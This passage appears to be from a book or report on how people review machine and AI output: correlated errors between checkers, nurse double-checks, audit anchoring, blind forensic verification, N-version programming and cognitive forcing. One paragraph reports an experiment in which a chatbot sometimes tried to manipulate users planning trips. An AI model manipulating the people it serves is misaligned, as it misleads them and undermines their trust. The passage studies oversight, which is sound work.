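The calculation also requires an error rate for the kind of case at hand. A system that is right 99% of the time overall may be wrong in a third of its cases involving rare diseases. A reviewer who relies on the overall rate will skip the checks that matter most. The reviewer may also save ten minutes by skipping a check, while someone else, such as a patient or customer, bears the loss if the output is wrong. If the organisation installed the system assuming that a person would check every output, the reviewer cannot safely decide alone to check fewer.

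### Rejecting good advice after an error

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) how people can also abandon a useful machine after seeing it make a mistake. Participants in their experiments bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to bet on the model, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

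One error should not usually change a reviewer's opinion much if the machine has a long record. If it was right in 90 of its first 100 cases, another mistake lowers its observed accuracy from 90% to 89%. A mistake in the fifth case after four successes is much more informative. The kind of mistake also matters. If a system has read the wrong column of a table, it makes sense for the reviewer to check that column in later reports, but not necessarily to reject everything else.

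Lyell and colleagues found that the medical students also overrode correct warnings and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of cases. Those who did often explained that the patient needed treatment for a particular condition or already took the medicine regularly. Some may have encountered false warnings in earlier cases, but their reasons suggest that they also misunderstood the danger.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians seem to have gained little from a language model that did well by itself. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model scored 16 percentage points higher on the same cases than physicians who used only conventional resources, while physicians with access to the model scored two points higher than that group. Some may have rejected good answers, and others may never have received them, because a model's answer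 depends on what the doctor asks and which details they include.

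## What makes a second check independent

An organisation can add a second reviewer to catch errors that the first misses. How much this helps depends on how often the two reviewers miss the same errors. Their checks are independent if the second reviewer is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it. Separating the reviewers doesn't guarantee independence, because two people who work in different buildings and never speak to each other can still miss the same errors.

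### Counting the errors that both checks miss

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer misses 10% of the errors that got past the first, so only 1% get past both. If the reviewers' miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is r, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the share of errors both reviewers would miss if their misses were unrelated. The second is the covariance, which accounts for their tendency to miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first reviewer misses 100. The second catches 45 of those, while an independent reviewer would have caught 90.

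Misses become correlated when the second reviewer has seen the first answer, when both use the same faulty source or when both misread the task in the same way. They also become correlated when both reviewers find the same cases hard, even if they have no contact. Suppose 80% of errors are easy to spot and each reviewer misses 2% of those, while the other 20% are hard and each reviewer misses 42% of them. Each reviewer then misses 10% of errors overall.

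| Number of reviewers | Errors missed by all, if all errors are equally hard | Errors missed by all, if some are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Each extra reviewer adds less in the last column because the errors that remain are mostly the hard ones.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) examines how nurses do this. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to identify errors.

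Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did a primed check on 92.5% of these, meaning one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result. They independently checked only 36 doses (1.0%). The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

For these doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval running from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that primed checks had no benefit over single checks, which is a little stronger than such a wide interval allows. The study also can't show whether independent checks would have worked better, because the nurses did so few of them.

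For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose under the policy whether to double-check, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, a statistically significant difference. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt that a colleague can resolve. But careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes, and the two explanations are hard to separate in an observational study.

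The checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. There is little good evidence that double-checking reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, ten of them observational. Only three were of good quality, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One of these found a significant association between double-checking and errors, one found none, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy.

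*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as showing that double-checking, as nurses practise it, is not effective. That goes too far, since a lack of good studies doesn't show that double-checking has no effect. An older comparison found fewer errors with two nurses, at 2.12 per 1,000 medicines compared with 2.98 with one. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) note in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* that the researchers doubted such a small difference mattered clinically.

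"Double-check" can mean several things. Zhao and colleagues point out that studies often count a documented second check as compliance, regardless of how nurses carried it out. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* reports that one of 16 English hospital trusts intended the second signature to confirm that the right patient was getting the right drug with the correct pump settings. Nurses in a focus group there thought it confirmed only what was in the bag or syringe. The trust's records could therefore show two signatures for every infusion even if no second person had checked the pump.

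Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses at three Swiss hospitals. Of these, 86% agreed that a second person's check can catch an individual's errors, but 45% also agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check. Two nurses can make the same mistake even if neither tells the other what to expect, because both may be working in the same noisy room and reading the same confusing prescription.

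A second check can also make people less careful. In the survey, 15% of the nurses admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30% said this of some colleagues. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors because they count on the other, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula, 12% of errors get past both. One reviewer who worked alone and missed 10% would do better.

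### Why agreement can mislead

Survey organisations that code written answers, or sort them into categories, have to choose between dependent and independent verification. Suppose a respondent gives her job as "I work with children in a hospital", and a coder files her under nurses. In dependent verification, a second coder sees that code and decides whether to change it. In independent verification, the second coder reads the written answer and chooses a code without seeing the first one, and someone resolves any differences.

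Dependent verification is quicker, but it can lead the second coder to check only whether "nurse" fits the respondent's answer, which it does. A coder who starts from the answer might notice that the respondent could equally be a teacher or a play therapist and look for more information, such as her qualifications.

If dependent verifiers change very few codes, either the coding is good or the verifiers are letting errors through. An organisation can find out by planting known errors and counting how many the verifiers catch. It can also have two people search the same batch for errors and compare their lists. If their misses are unrelated, then

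estimated number of errors = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

This estimate depends heavily on independence. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 errors and each person finds 900 of them.

| | Unrelated misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by both | 810 | 855 |
| Errors found by at least one | 990 | 945 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 10 | 2 |
| Actual number missed by both | 10 | 55 |

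When two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, their lists overlap more, so the estimated number of remaining errors is close to zero. The actual number is more than five times what it would be if their misses were unrelated. Close agreement between reviewers is reassuring only if there is some other reason to think they don't tend to miss the same errors.

### Auditors who have seen the client's figure

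Auditors use a test, called an analytical procedure, whose value depends on independence. The auditor estimates what a company's figure should be, for example from past sales and profit margins, and compares the estimate with the reported figure. The American auditing standard on these procedures specifies that the auditor must develop this expectation. Bell and Wright (1997) explain in *When Judgment Counts* that the wording matters because an auditor who starts from the reported profit may see nothing unexpected, even if business conditions have changed and an unchanged profit should look suspicious. A company that wants to impress investors also has a reason to report steady growth.

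In 1982, Kinney and Uecker found signs of anchoring among experienced auditors and suggested that it may be important to form an expectation without considering the client's recorded figure. Later experiments confirmed that auditors who know the figure make estimates closer to it. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance of Analytical Procedures?*, investigated what those auditors do next.

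In one experiment, 59 senior auditors received a case about a company that reported a gross profit of $20.0 million, which was $1 million too high. All the auditors had the company's earlier accounts and other background information, but only 31 saw the reported profit before making their own estimate. Those 31 estimated $19.7 million on average, compared with $18.1 million among the 28 who had not seen it.

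The correct profit was about $19.0 million, so the average estimate of the auditors who had not seen the client's figure was slightly further from the truth. It was still more useful because it was $1.9 million below the reported figure, a gap that needed an explanation, while the other group's average was only $0.3 million below. A second estimate can reveal an error without being more accurate than the first, as long as it isn't wrong in the same direction.

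All the auditors then received the reported figures, and their manager in the case asked them to investigate the rise in profit. They had five possible causes to choose from, each with the results of an audit test. Two causes were innocent, such as cheaper raw materials, and three were accounting errors. The true cause was that the company had not updated its standard costs (the planned costs it used in its accounts) to match its actual spending.

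Only 4 of the 31 auditors who had seen the profit early identified this cause, fewer than the six or so expected from guessing. Of the other 28 auditors, 15 identified it. About 65% of those who had seen the profit early chose an innocent explanation, compared with about 15% of the others.

Recognising the right evidence did not always lead auditors to the right cause. Six of the auditors who had seen the profit early ranked the test for the true cause as the most relevant, but only two of them chose that cause. In the other group, 14 of 16 did. The numbers are small, but several pilots on the Cheyenne flight behaved similarly, accepting the computer's route even after looking at a better alternative.

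Pike and colleagues explain their results by selective accessibility, the theory of anchoring that has since done poorly in replications, but the findings don't depend on it. An auditor who has estimated $19.7 million may see less reason to suspect an error in a reported $20.0 million, and so interpret ambiguous test results more favorably.

Auditors usually have access to the current figures from the start, so Pike and colleagues do not think firms can simply require them to make an estimate first. They also cite earlier studies in which instructions, experience and accountability failed to remove the bias.

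#### Checking the client's model

An auditor can also lose independence by accepting the client's method. This is a particular risk with assets that rarely trade, because the company has to estimate their value with a model. Auditing standards allow the auditor to test the company's process, make a separate estimate or look at later events, such as a sale of the asset. For *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to find out why these audits kept going wrong. According to *Effects of Procedure Frame, Procedure Verifiability, and Audit Efficiency Pressure* (Maksymov, Nelson and Kinney, 2012), an earlier version of the study found that auditors mostly tested the company's process, verifying parts of its model and paying too little attention to whether the resulting estimate was reasonable.

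Suppose a company's model assumes rents will rise by 8% a year. An auditor can trace every input to a document and repeat every calculation without asking whether 8% is plausible. The auditor's answer will then agree with the company's because both rely on the same assumption.

Maksymov and colleagues suggest one reason for this habit. A supervisor can easily confirm that an auditor has repeated a calculation, but can less easily confirm that the auditor has thought hard enough about an assumption. They asked 49 audit managers to plan the hours for 15 procedures. Some instructions were to check whether the company's choices were appropriate, and others were to check whether they were not appropriate. On average, the managers planned 26 hours with the positive wording and strong pressure to be efficient, and 42 hours with the negative wording and little pressure. The wording had about three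 times as much effect on procedures whose quality was hard for others to verify.

Auditors who plan more hours may not find more errors, particularly if they spend the extra time repeating the same calculations. In a separate experiment, reported in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) helped auditors recognise unreasonable estimates by changing how the auditors thought about the evidence. The auditors made better use of contradictory information from other parts of the audit, and they did not improve simply by working harder.

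### Blind verification in forensic science

After a forensic examiner decides whether two fingerprints match, a colleague often verifies the decision. In blind verification, the colleague examines the prints without knowing the first examiner's conclusion.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates how many false negatives a second examiner would catch. A false negative occurs when an examiner decides that two prints from the same finger do not match. The examiners who later took a retest had made this mistake in 8.8% of such comparisons. If examiners' misses were unrelated, a colleague with the same miss rate would repeat about 9% of the errors. The researchers estimated that a colleague would actually fail to contradict 19% of them and catch the other 81%.

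When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they repeated 30% of their false negatives. A colleague is therefore a better check than the same examiner looking again, though looking again still caught most of the errors. The researchers attribute part of the colleague's advantage to differences in skill. A few examiners made a disproportionate share of the errors, so a colleague chosen at random would probably be more skilled than the person who made the mistake. These figures don't measure how well blind verification catches false matches, which could help to convict an innocent person.

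Many forensic verifiers know the first examiner's conclusion. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes an examiner who declared a false match in a proficiency test. The examiner reported that a qualified colleague had verified the conclusion "independently, but not blinded" and agreed without further discussion.

The same article cites the only study of how verification affects firearms examinations. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second examiner was blind. For example, if 2% of ordinary verifications ended in disagreement, about 9% of blind ones would. The difference was larger when the first examiner had a higher professional status, such as permission to testify in court, which suggests that some examiners deferred to their seniors. But the study used real casework, where the correct answer is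 usually unknown, so some of the additional disagreements could have been mistakes by the second examiner rather than errors caught.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* calls non-blind verification worse than ineffective, because it can give the impression that several examiners reached the same conclusion independently. This objection is serious if a court treats the second opinion as new evidence. A verifier who knows the first conclusion could still catch a simple mistake, such as a mislabelled sample, so the check may still be useful within the laboratory.

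*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes blind verification in the firearms section of the Houston Forensic Science Center. Managers select a case and hide the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second. A manager records both conclusions before the examiners discuss them, so neither can revise an answer unnoticed after hearing the other's. The laboratory also slips in test cases made from its own firearms, for which it knows the right answer. But *Blind testing in firearms* reports that managers selected only one case a month for blind verification. In a typical case, the second examiner could still see the first one's conclusions.

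### Programs written separately

Two checkers who find the same things hard will tend to make mistakes on the same cases, even if the second never sees the first's answer. The best-known test of this comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong.

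John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two universities, in Virginia and California, 27 students each wrote a program for a simulated anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

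The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment and its successors. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

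Writing two programs separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one California program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about once in three million cases, but the California program failed on all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed. Another pair, written just as separately by students at different universities, failed together 15 times, close to the 11 that chance predicted.

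Separate development still helped a great deal. One can calculate the average result for all groups of three programs from the published counts, assuming that the majority vote fails whenever at least two of the three do.

| System | Average failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Three programs, if failures were independent | About 1 |
| Three programs, with the failures that occurred | About 37 |

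Three programs failed about 19 times less often than one, but more than 30 times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs but would have greatly overestimated their safety. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method can work but may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, experiments cannot establish that different versions fail independently. If two programs each failed once in a million runs, and did so independently, they would fail together once in a trillion runs, and nobody could run enough tests to confirm that rate.

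#### Why the programs shared faults

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision. For example, the cosines of 0° and 1° are both 1.000 to three decimal places, so a program could treat two different angles as equal.

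Other students had to test whether three points lay on a straight line. They measured the angle at one point but forgot that, when the points are in line, this angle can be either 0° or 180°, depending on which point is in the middle. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

A shared specification can lead everyone to the same mistake. If the request for unit sales had said only "sales", the manager's colleagues might all have misread it in the same way. Knight and Leveson did not think this had happened in their experiment. An earlier project had exposed ambiguities in the specification, and they judged that none of the common faults came from the specification. Similar training at one university does not explain the faults either, because in their preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs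 from both universities. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

They also suggested that testing might leave common faults behind. Compilers and tests may catch one person's careless slip more easily than a subtle misunderstanding that many people share. If so, the errors that survive one round of review will be more alike than the original errors, and a second round of the same kind will catch a smaller share of them than its overall detection rate.

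The experiment's programmers were students, and their programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines). Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result would hold for all software. But the program by their most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others, so inexperience alone does not explain the shared faults. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Shape of Code reports that the AI-written programs also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

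Some engineers had proposed testing two programs against each other and treating an answer as correct whenever both agreed. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this would never reveal a fault that produced the same wrong answer in both. Disagreement reveals an error but not which program made it, so the system needs a safe response. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. A reviewer whose answer differs from the machine's also needs a safe response, such as taking time to investigate or consulting a third person. Otherwise, the reviewer may just accept the machine's answer.

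Knight and Leveson doubted that separate work alone would produce enough variety. They thought software might need something like the practice of hardware engineers, who study how several components could fail for the same reason and then deliberately change the designs. A colleague checking the sales report could similarly count units in the warehouse's delivery records instead of relying on the same accounts as the AI system.

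## Judging first and seeing the machine's answer afterwards

A reviewer who works alone can still get some of the benefit of a blind second check by writing down a judgement before looking at the output. The output cannot influence that first judgement, and comparing the two shows which cases need another look.

Doctors used cognitive forcing of this kind before they had AI tools, such as a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" that makes them pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice and tested three ways of holding the advice back.

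### Holding back the advice

In the "update" procedure, people answer the question alone, then see the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and keep or change their answer. In the "on demand" procedure, the suggestion stays hidden unless people click a button. In the "wait" procedure, people see a message that the AI is processing the image, and the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.

Only the update procedure guarantees that people make their own judgement before seeing the advice. People can spend the 30 seconds thinking about something else, and anyone who clicks the button out of habit sees the advice before making a judgement.

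The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. For each one, they had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements. One group worked without the AI, and two groups saw its suggestions and explanations immediately. The other three groups each used one of the forcing procedures.

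People in the forcing groups followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the advice immediately, but they still followed some in cases they would have decided better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the procedures that reduced overreliance the most, which they found harder to use and trusted less. Outside an experiment, reviewers who resent a step can enter any answer to get past it.

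The procedures helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, a personality trait that means being motivated to engage in effortful thinking. An organisation that introduces forcing procedures may therefore see the least improvement in the reviewers who were least inclined to think hard about the output.

### Radiologists who answered first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two orders of review among specialists doing a familiar task. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings each showed. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray (the one-step workflow). The other eight marked the findings alone, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answers (the two-step workflow).

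The AI gave a confidence level for each finding, and a red triangle appeared next to those at 60% or above. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the same images earlier. They deliberately included many images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
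| Findings marked present when the AI had flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Present findings missed | 16% | 17% |
| Absent findings marked present | 8% | 9% |
| Images on which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The findings just above and below the 60% line give the clearest evidence of anchoring. Confidence levels of 58% and 62% mean nearly the same thing, but only the second produces a red triangle. In the one-step workflow, radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the line as present and 48% of those just above it. In the two-step workflow, they marked 25% and 40%. Answering first roughly halved the difference, from 28 percentage points to 15.

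The order made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists marked it present 67% of the time in the one-step workflow and 65% in the two-step workflow. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings, which would have reduced the red triangle's influence.

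Weaker anchoring did not make the two-step group more accurate. Its overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the one-step group and 94% for the AI alone. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%. The two-step group also missed slightly more findings and raised slightly more false alarms, but the experiment was too small to establish these differences.

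On findings that experts tend to agree about, the one-step group, which saw the AI's answer immediately, did better than the group that answered first when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%). By the break-even formula for imperfect aids, answering first would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than a third of these findings. The percentages are too uncertain to use that as a threshold, but a procedure that catches more errors can lower overall accuracy if the machine is usually right.

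Earlier experiments with members of the public also gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which people's predictions improved only marginally when they made their own before seeing the machine's. They also cite an experiment by Fogliato and two other researchers in which the order made no detectable difference.

### Holding on to the first answer

The radiologists in the two-step workflow changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's answers. They switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it.

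The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how often the radiologists were right to keep an answer that the AI disagreed with. Each finding was either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in every disagreement. The radiologists' final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was 4 percentage points more accurate. The AI must therefore have been right and the radiologists wrong on about 7.5% of all findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%, so the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The same calculation gives about two-thirds for the one-step group, so the order of review cannot be the only reason that radiologists underused good advice.

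Always siding with the AI would not necessarily have been better for the dogs. The AI raised fewer false alarms than the two-step group but missed slightly more findings (18% compared with 17%). If missing a tumour is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, the radiologists' answers could be preferable despite being less accurate overall.

A person's own first answer can still become an anchor. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes extra effort, and the radiologists in their study often spent little time on the AI's assessment. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, a study of mental health practitioners, found that they mostly favoured AI suggestions that matched what they already believed, and that those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of suggestions that did not. In *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*,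 De Brito Duarte and Campos warn that cognitive forcing may reduce some biases and worsen others.

The loss can be large when the machine is much more accurate than the reviewer. In the earlier example, the reviewer's errors had a standard deviation of 10 and the machine's had a standard deviation of 5. A reviewer who moved only 30% of the way towards the machine's estimate would have errors with a standard deviation of 7.2, compared with 5 if they copied the machine.

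Answering first is most useful because it reveals disagreements with the machine, but the radiologists in the two-step workflow made little use of them. When they marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the one-step workflow. An organisation could instead automatically send important disagreements to a second reviewer, who would have no first answer to defend. This would add work only for those cases.

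The radiologists in the two-step workflow also felt that the AI did little to speed them up, rating it 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2 in the one-step workflow. Both groups actually averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the groups were small and individual speeds varied widely, so the study could have missed a real difference of a minute per image.

### Comments on finished work

A machine can also review a person's work without proposing a complete answer. In a critiquing system, the person works through the problem on a computer, and the program compares each step with its own rules. It comments only when it detects a possible mistake, and the person decides whether to change anything.

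Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested such a system in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999). It was designed to help laboratory staff identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could react dangerously with a transfusion. Staff do this partly by ruling out antibodies that do not fit the test results. If they rule one out too soon, the program can flag the mistake before it affects the final answer. Staff who received this feedback made fewer wrong identifications than those who did not.

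When a program critiques a person's work, the person still frames the problem and looks for the evidence. Such a program could have helped the pilots who planned routes around storms, for example by pointing out that a leg they had drawn ran into a headwind, without showing them a complete route. But the program has to be able to follow the person's reasoning, which is easier for a task with standard steps than for writing a legal opinion.

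People can also take the absence of a comment as approval, as the medical students seem to have done when their prescribing software failed to warn them about a dangerous medicine. Critiquing therefore protects against following a machine's proposal, but it can encourage omission errors.

### Arguing against the output

Reviewers who have already seen an output can still write down reasons it might be wrong before they accept it. Psychologists call this "considering the opposite". It is meant to counteract the confidence people gain from explaining only why an answer might be right.

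Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked car experts to estimate the value of a used car after hearing someone else's figure. The figure influenced the experts less if they had first given reasons why it might be inappropriate. This is useful evidence about professionals, but in such an experiment any movement away from the anchor looks like an improvement. A reviewer who lists objections to every output may also reject more of the correct ones.

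Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two milder forms of this kind of questioning on AI-assisted writing. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI-written plan and draft for each of five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their group's questions, then rated it again and wrote feedback.

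One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked a button to continue.

People who looked for assumptions accepted wrong output least often, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed to a statistically significant degree, but neither differed significantly from the control group. This comparison therefore doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit either.

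Another analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. In it, the group that looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. But this analysis also reverses the order of the other groups and makes the tasks with errors look easier than those without. It most likely counted inaccurate answers as accurate and vice versa. If so, it would support the abstract's claim, but the published text doesn't resolve the contradiction.

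The questions also started from the plan that participants were supposed to be judging, so a reviewer answering them is still thinking in the terms set by the model's output. In one task, the error was a missing step, which nobody could select as the most critical step. The assumptions came mostly from multiple-choice options written by GPT-4o, which had also written the plans.

Participants nevertheless rated the what-if questions as more helpful. Their opinions did not match what worked, just as participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues disliked procedures that were effective.

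### When forcing does not help

Shrika Vejandla and colleagues (2026) described a test of cognitive forcing in decisions about mental health emergencies in *Scientific Reports*. The study had 373 participants and concerned the risk of violence, according to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Watchdog*. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

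An earlier experiment on the same kind of decision suggests a possible reason. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice, but when a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

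Bias of this kind is hard to detect in a single case. Suppose 100 emergencies involve men from one group and 100 involve men from another, and 20 in each hundred are ambiguous enough to justify either response. If the AI recommends the police for all the ambiguous cases in one group and none in the other, each recommendation looks reasonable. Thinking harder about one emergency won't reveal the bias, because it appears only in the totals. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people could recognise a bad suggestion from the ingredients.

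Ambiguity also makes it easy to abandon a first judgement. Someone who only slightly favoured sending medical help has little reason to insist on it when the AI recommends the police. This would explain why forcing can fail even when people's own decisions are unbiased, but it remains a conjecture.

Changing the form of the advice worked better in the 2022 experiment. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of recommending an action, participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions. They still had to decide for themselves how to respond to the information.

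Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found no clear benefit from forcing in their own experiment. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. Without protection, people followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from writing the responses.

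### The cost of a first judgement

Answering first takes time on every case, including the many where the machine is right. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers who see each output from the start catch 20 of the errors and reject 19 of the 950 correct outputs. If they answer first, which takes two more minutes per case, they catch 30 errors but also reject 38 correct outputs.

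The organisation has then spent 33 hours to catch ten more errors, or 3.3 hours for each. It has also made almost two additional needless rejections per error caught. This could be worthwhile in cancer screening but a waste of time in sorting customer emails.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest choosing the workflow for each finding according to the AI's confidence. Reviewers could answer first only when its confidence is low. This saves time but doesn't protect against high-confidence errors. An organisation can catch some of those by also having reviewers answer first on randomly selected cases. These cases show how often the machine and an uninfluenced reviewer disagree, including on output that nobody had reason to doubt.

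A first answer is useful only if the reviewer seriously attempts it. In the radiology experiment, every finding defaulted to "absent", so an absent mark could mean that the radiologist had ruled the finding out or had never considered it. A form that starts blank would at least distinguish the two.

### What to write down when the reviewer cannot answer

Reviewers often use a machine because they could not produce the answer themselves, or not in the time available. Making them guess first would add little information and might give them a bad anchor. They can still decide beforehand what criteria a good answer must meet.

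Suppose a company asks an AI system to estimate the cost of moving its office. The reviewer cannot price the move but can write down some requirements before opening the report:

- **Acceptance criteria:** the estimate must include removal costs, building work and any months in which the company pays rent on both offices.
- **Expected range:** the total should be between £200,000 and £400,000.
- **Options:** the report should compare moving with staying and with giving up part of the present office.

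The criteria help the reviewer notice costs that the report leaves out, and the list of options makes it harder to accept the report's framing by default. The pilots on the Cheyenne flight, for example, could have written down beforehand that any route must remain safe if the storms moved.

An expected range catches large errors better than small ones. Suppose the reviewer's guess of £300,000 comes from a method whose errors have a standard deviation of £50,000, and the range extends £100,000 either side. About 5% of correct estimates would fall outside it. An estimate wrong by £150,000 would fall outside about 84% of the time, compared with about 16% for one wrong by £50,000. A narrower range would catch more errors but also reject more correct estimates.

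The reviewer also has to keep the range fixed after seeing the output. If the upper limit was £400,000 and the report gives £450,000, the reviewer should find out which cost explains the difference before changing the limit. The limit may have been too low, but it is tempting to assume so after seeing a higher figure.

Programmers can commit themselves more precisely by writing tests before they read a machine's code. For a program that calculates delivery charges, they might specify the correct charge for an ordinary parcel, an overweight one and an address abroad. They can work out these three charges without knowing how to write the program. The code could still fail on a case they did not think of, such as an order with no items.

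None of the experiments on forcing described here tested such criteria, so the case for them is partly an inference. The closest evidence comes from the auditors, who were better at finding the cause of a misstatement when they had formed an expectation before seeing the client's figure. They had enough background information to make a reasonable estimate, but a reviewer who knows little about a subject may write criteria that a wrong answer easily meets.

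## Explanations, warnings and the cost of checking

Designers can let reviewers see the output from the start, instead of making them answer first, and add something to it, such as an explanation, a link to a source, a mark on doubtful passages or a warning. These are easy to add, but they help only if they make wrong answers easier to recognise, and many don't.

### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

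Suppose the AI system that wrongly reported a 25% rise in sales adds that online orders were strong and that the company opened two shops in the spring. Both statements may be true, but they would fit a 4% rise just as well, so they don't test the figure. A reviewer who judges the report by its consistency will still feel surer of the 25%, because the added details agree with it.

How much surer the reviewer should feel depends on how often wrong answers come with equally good explanations:

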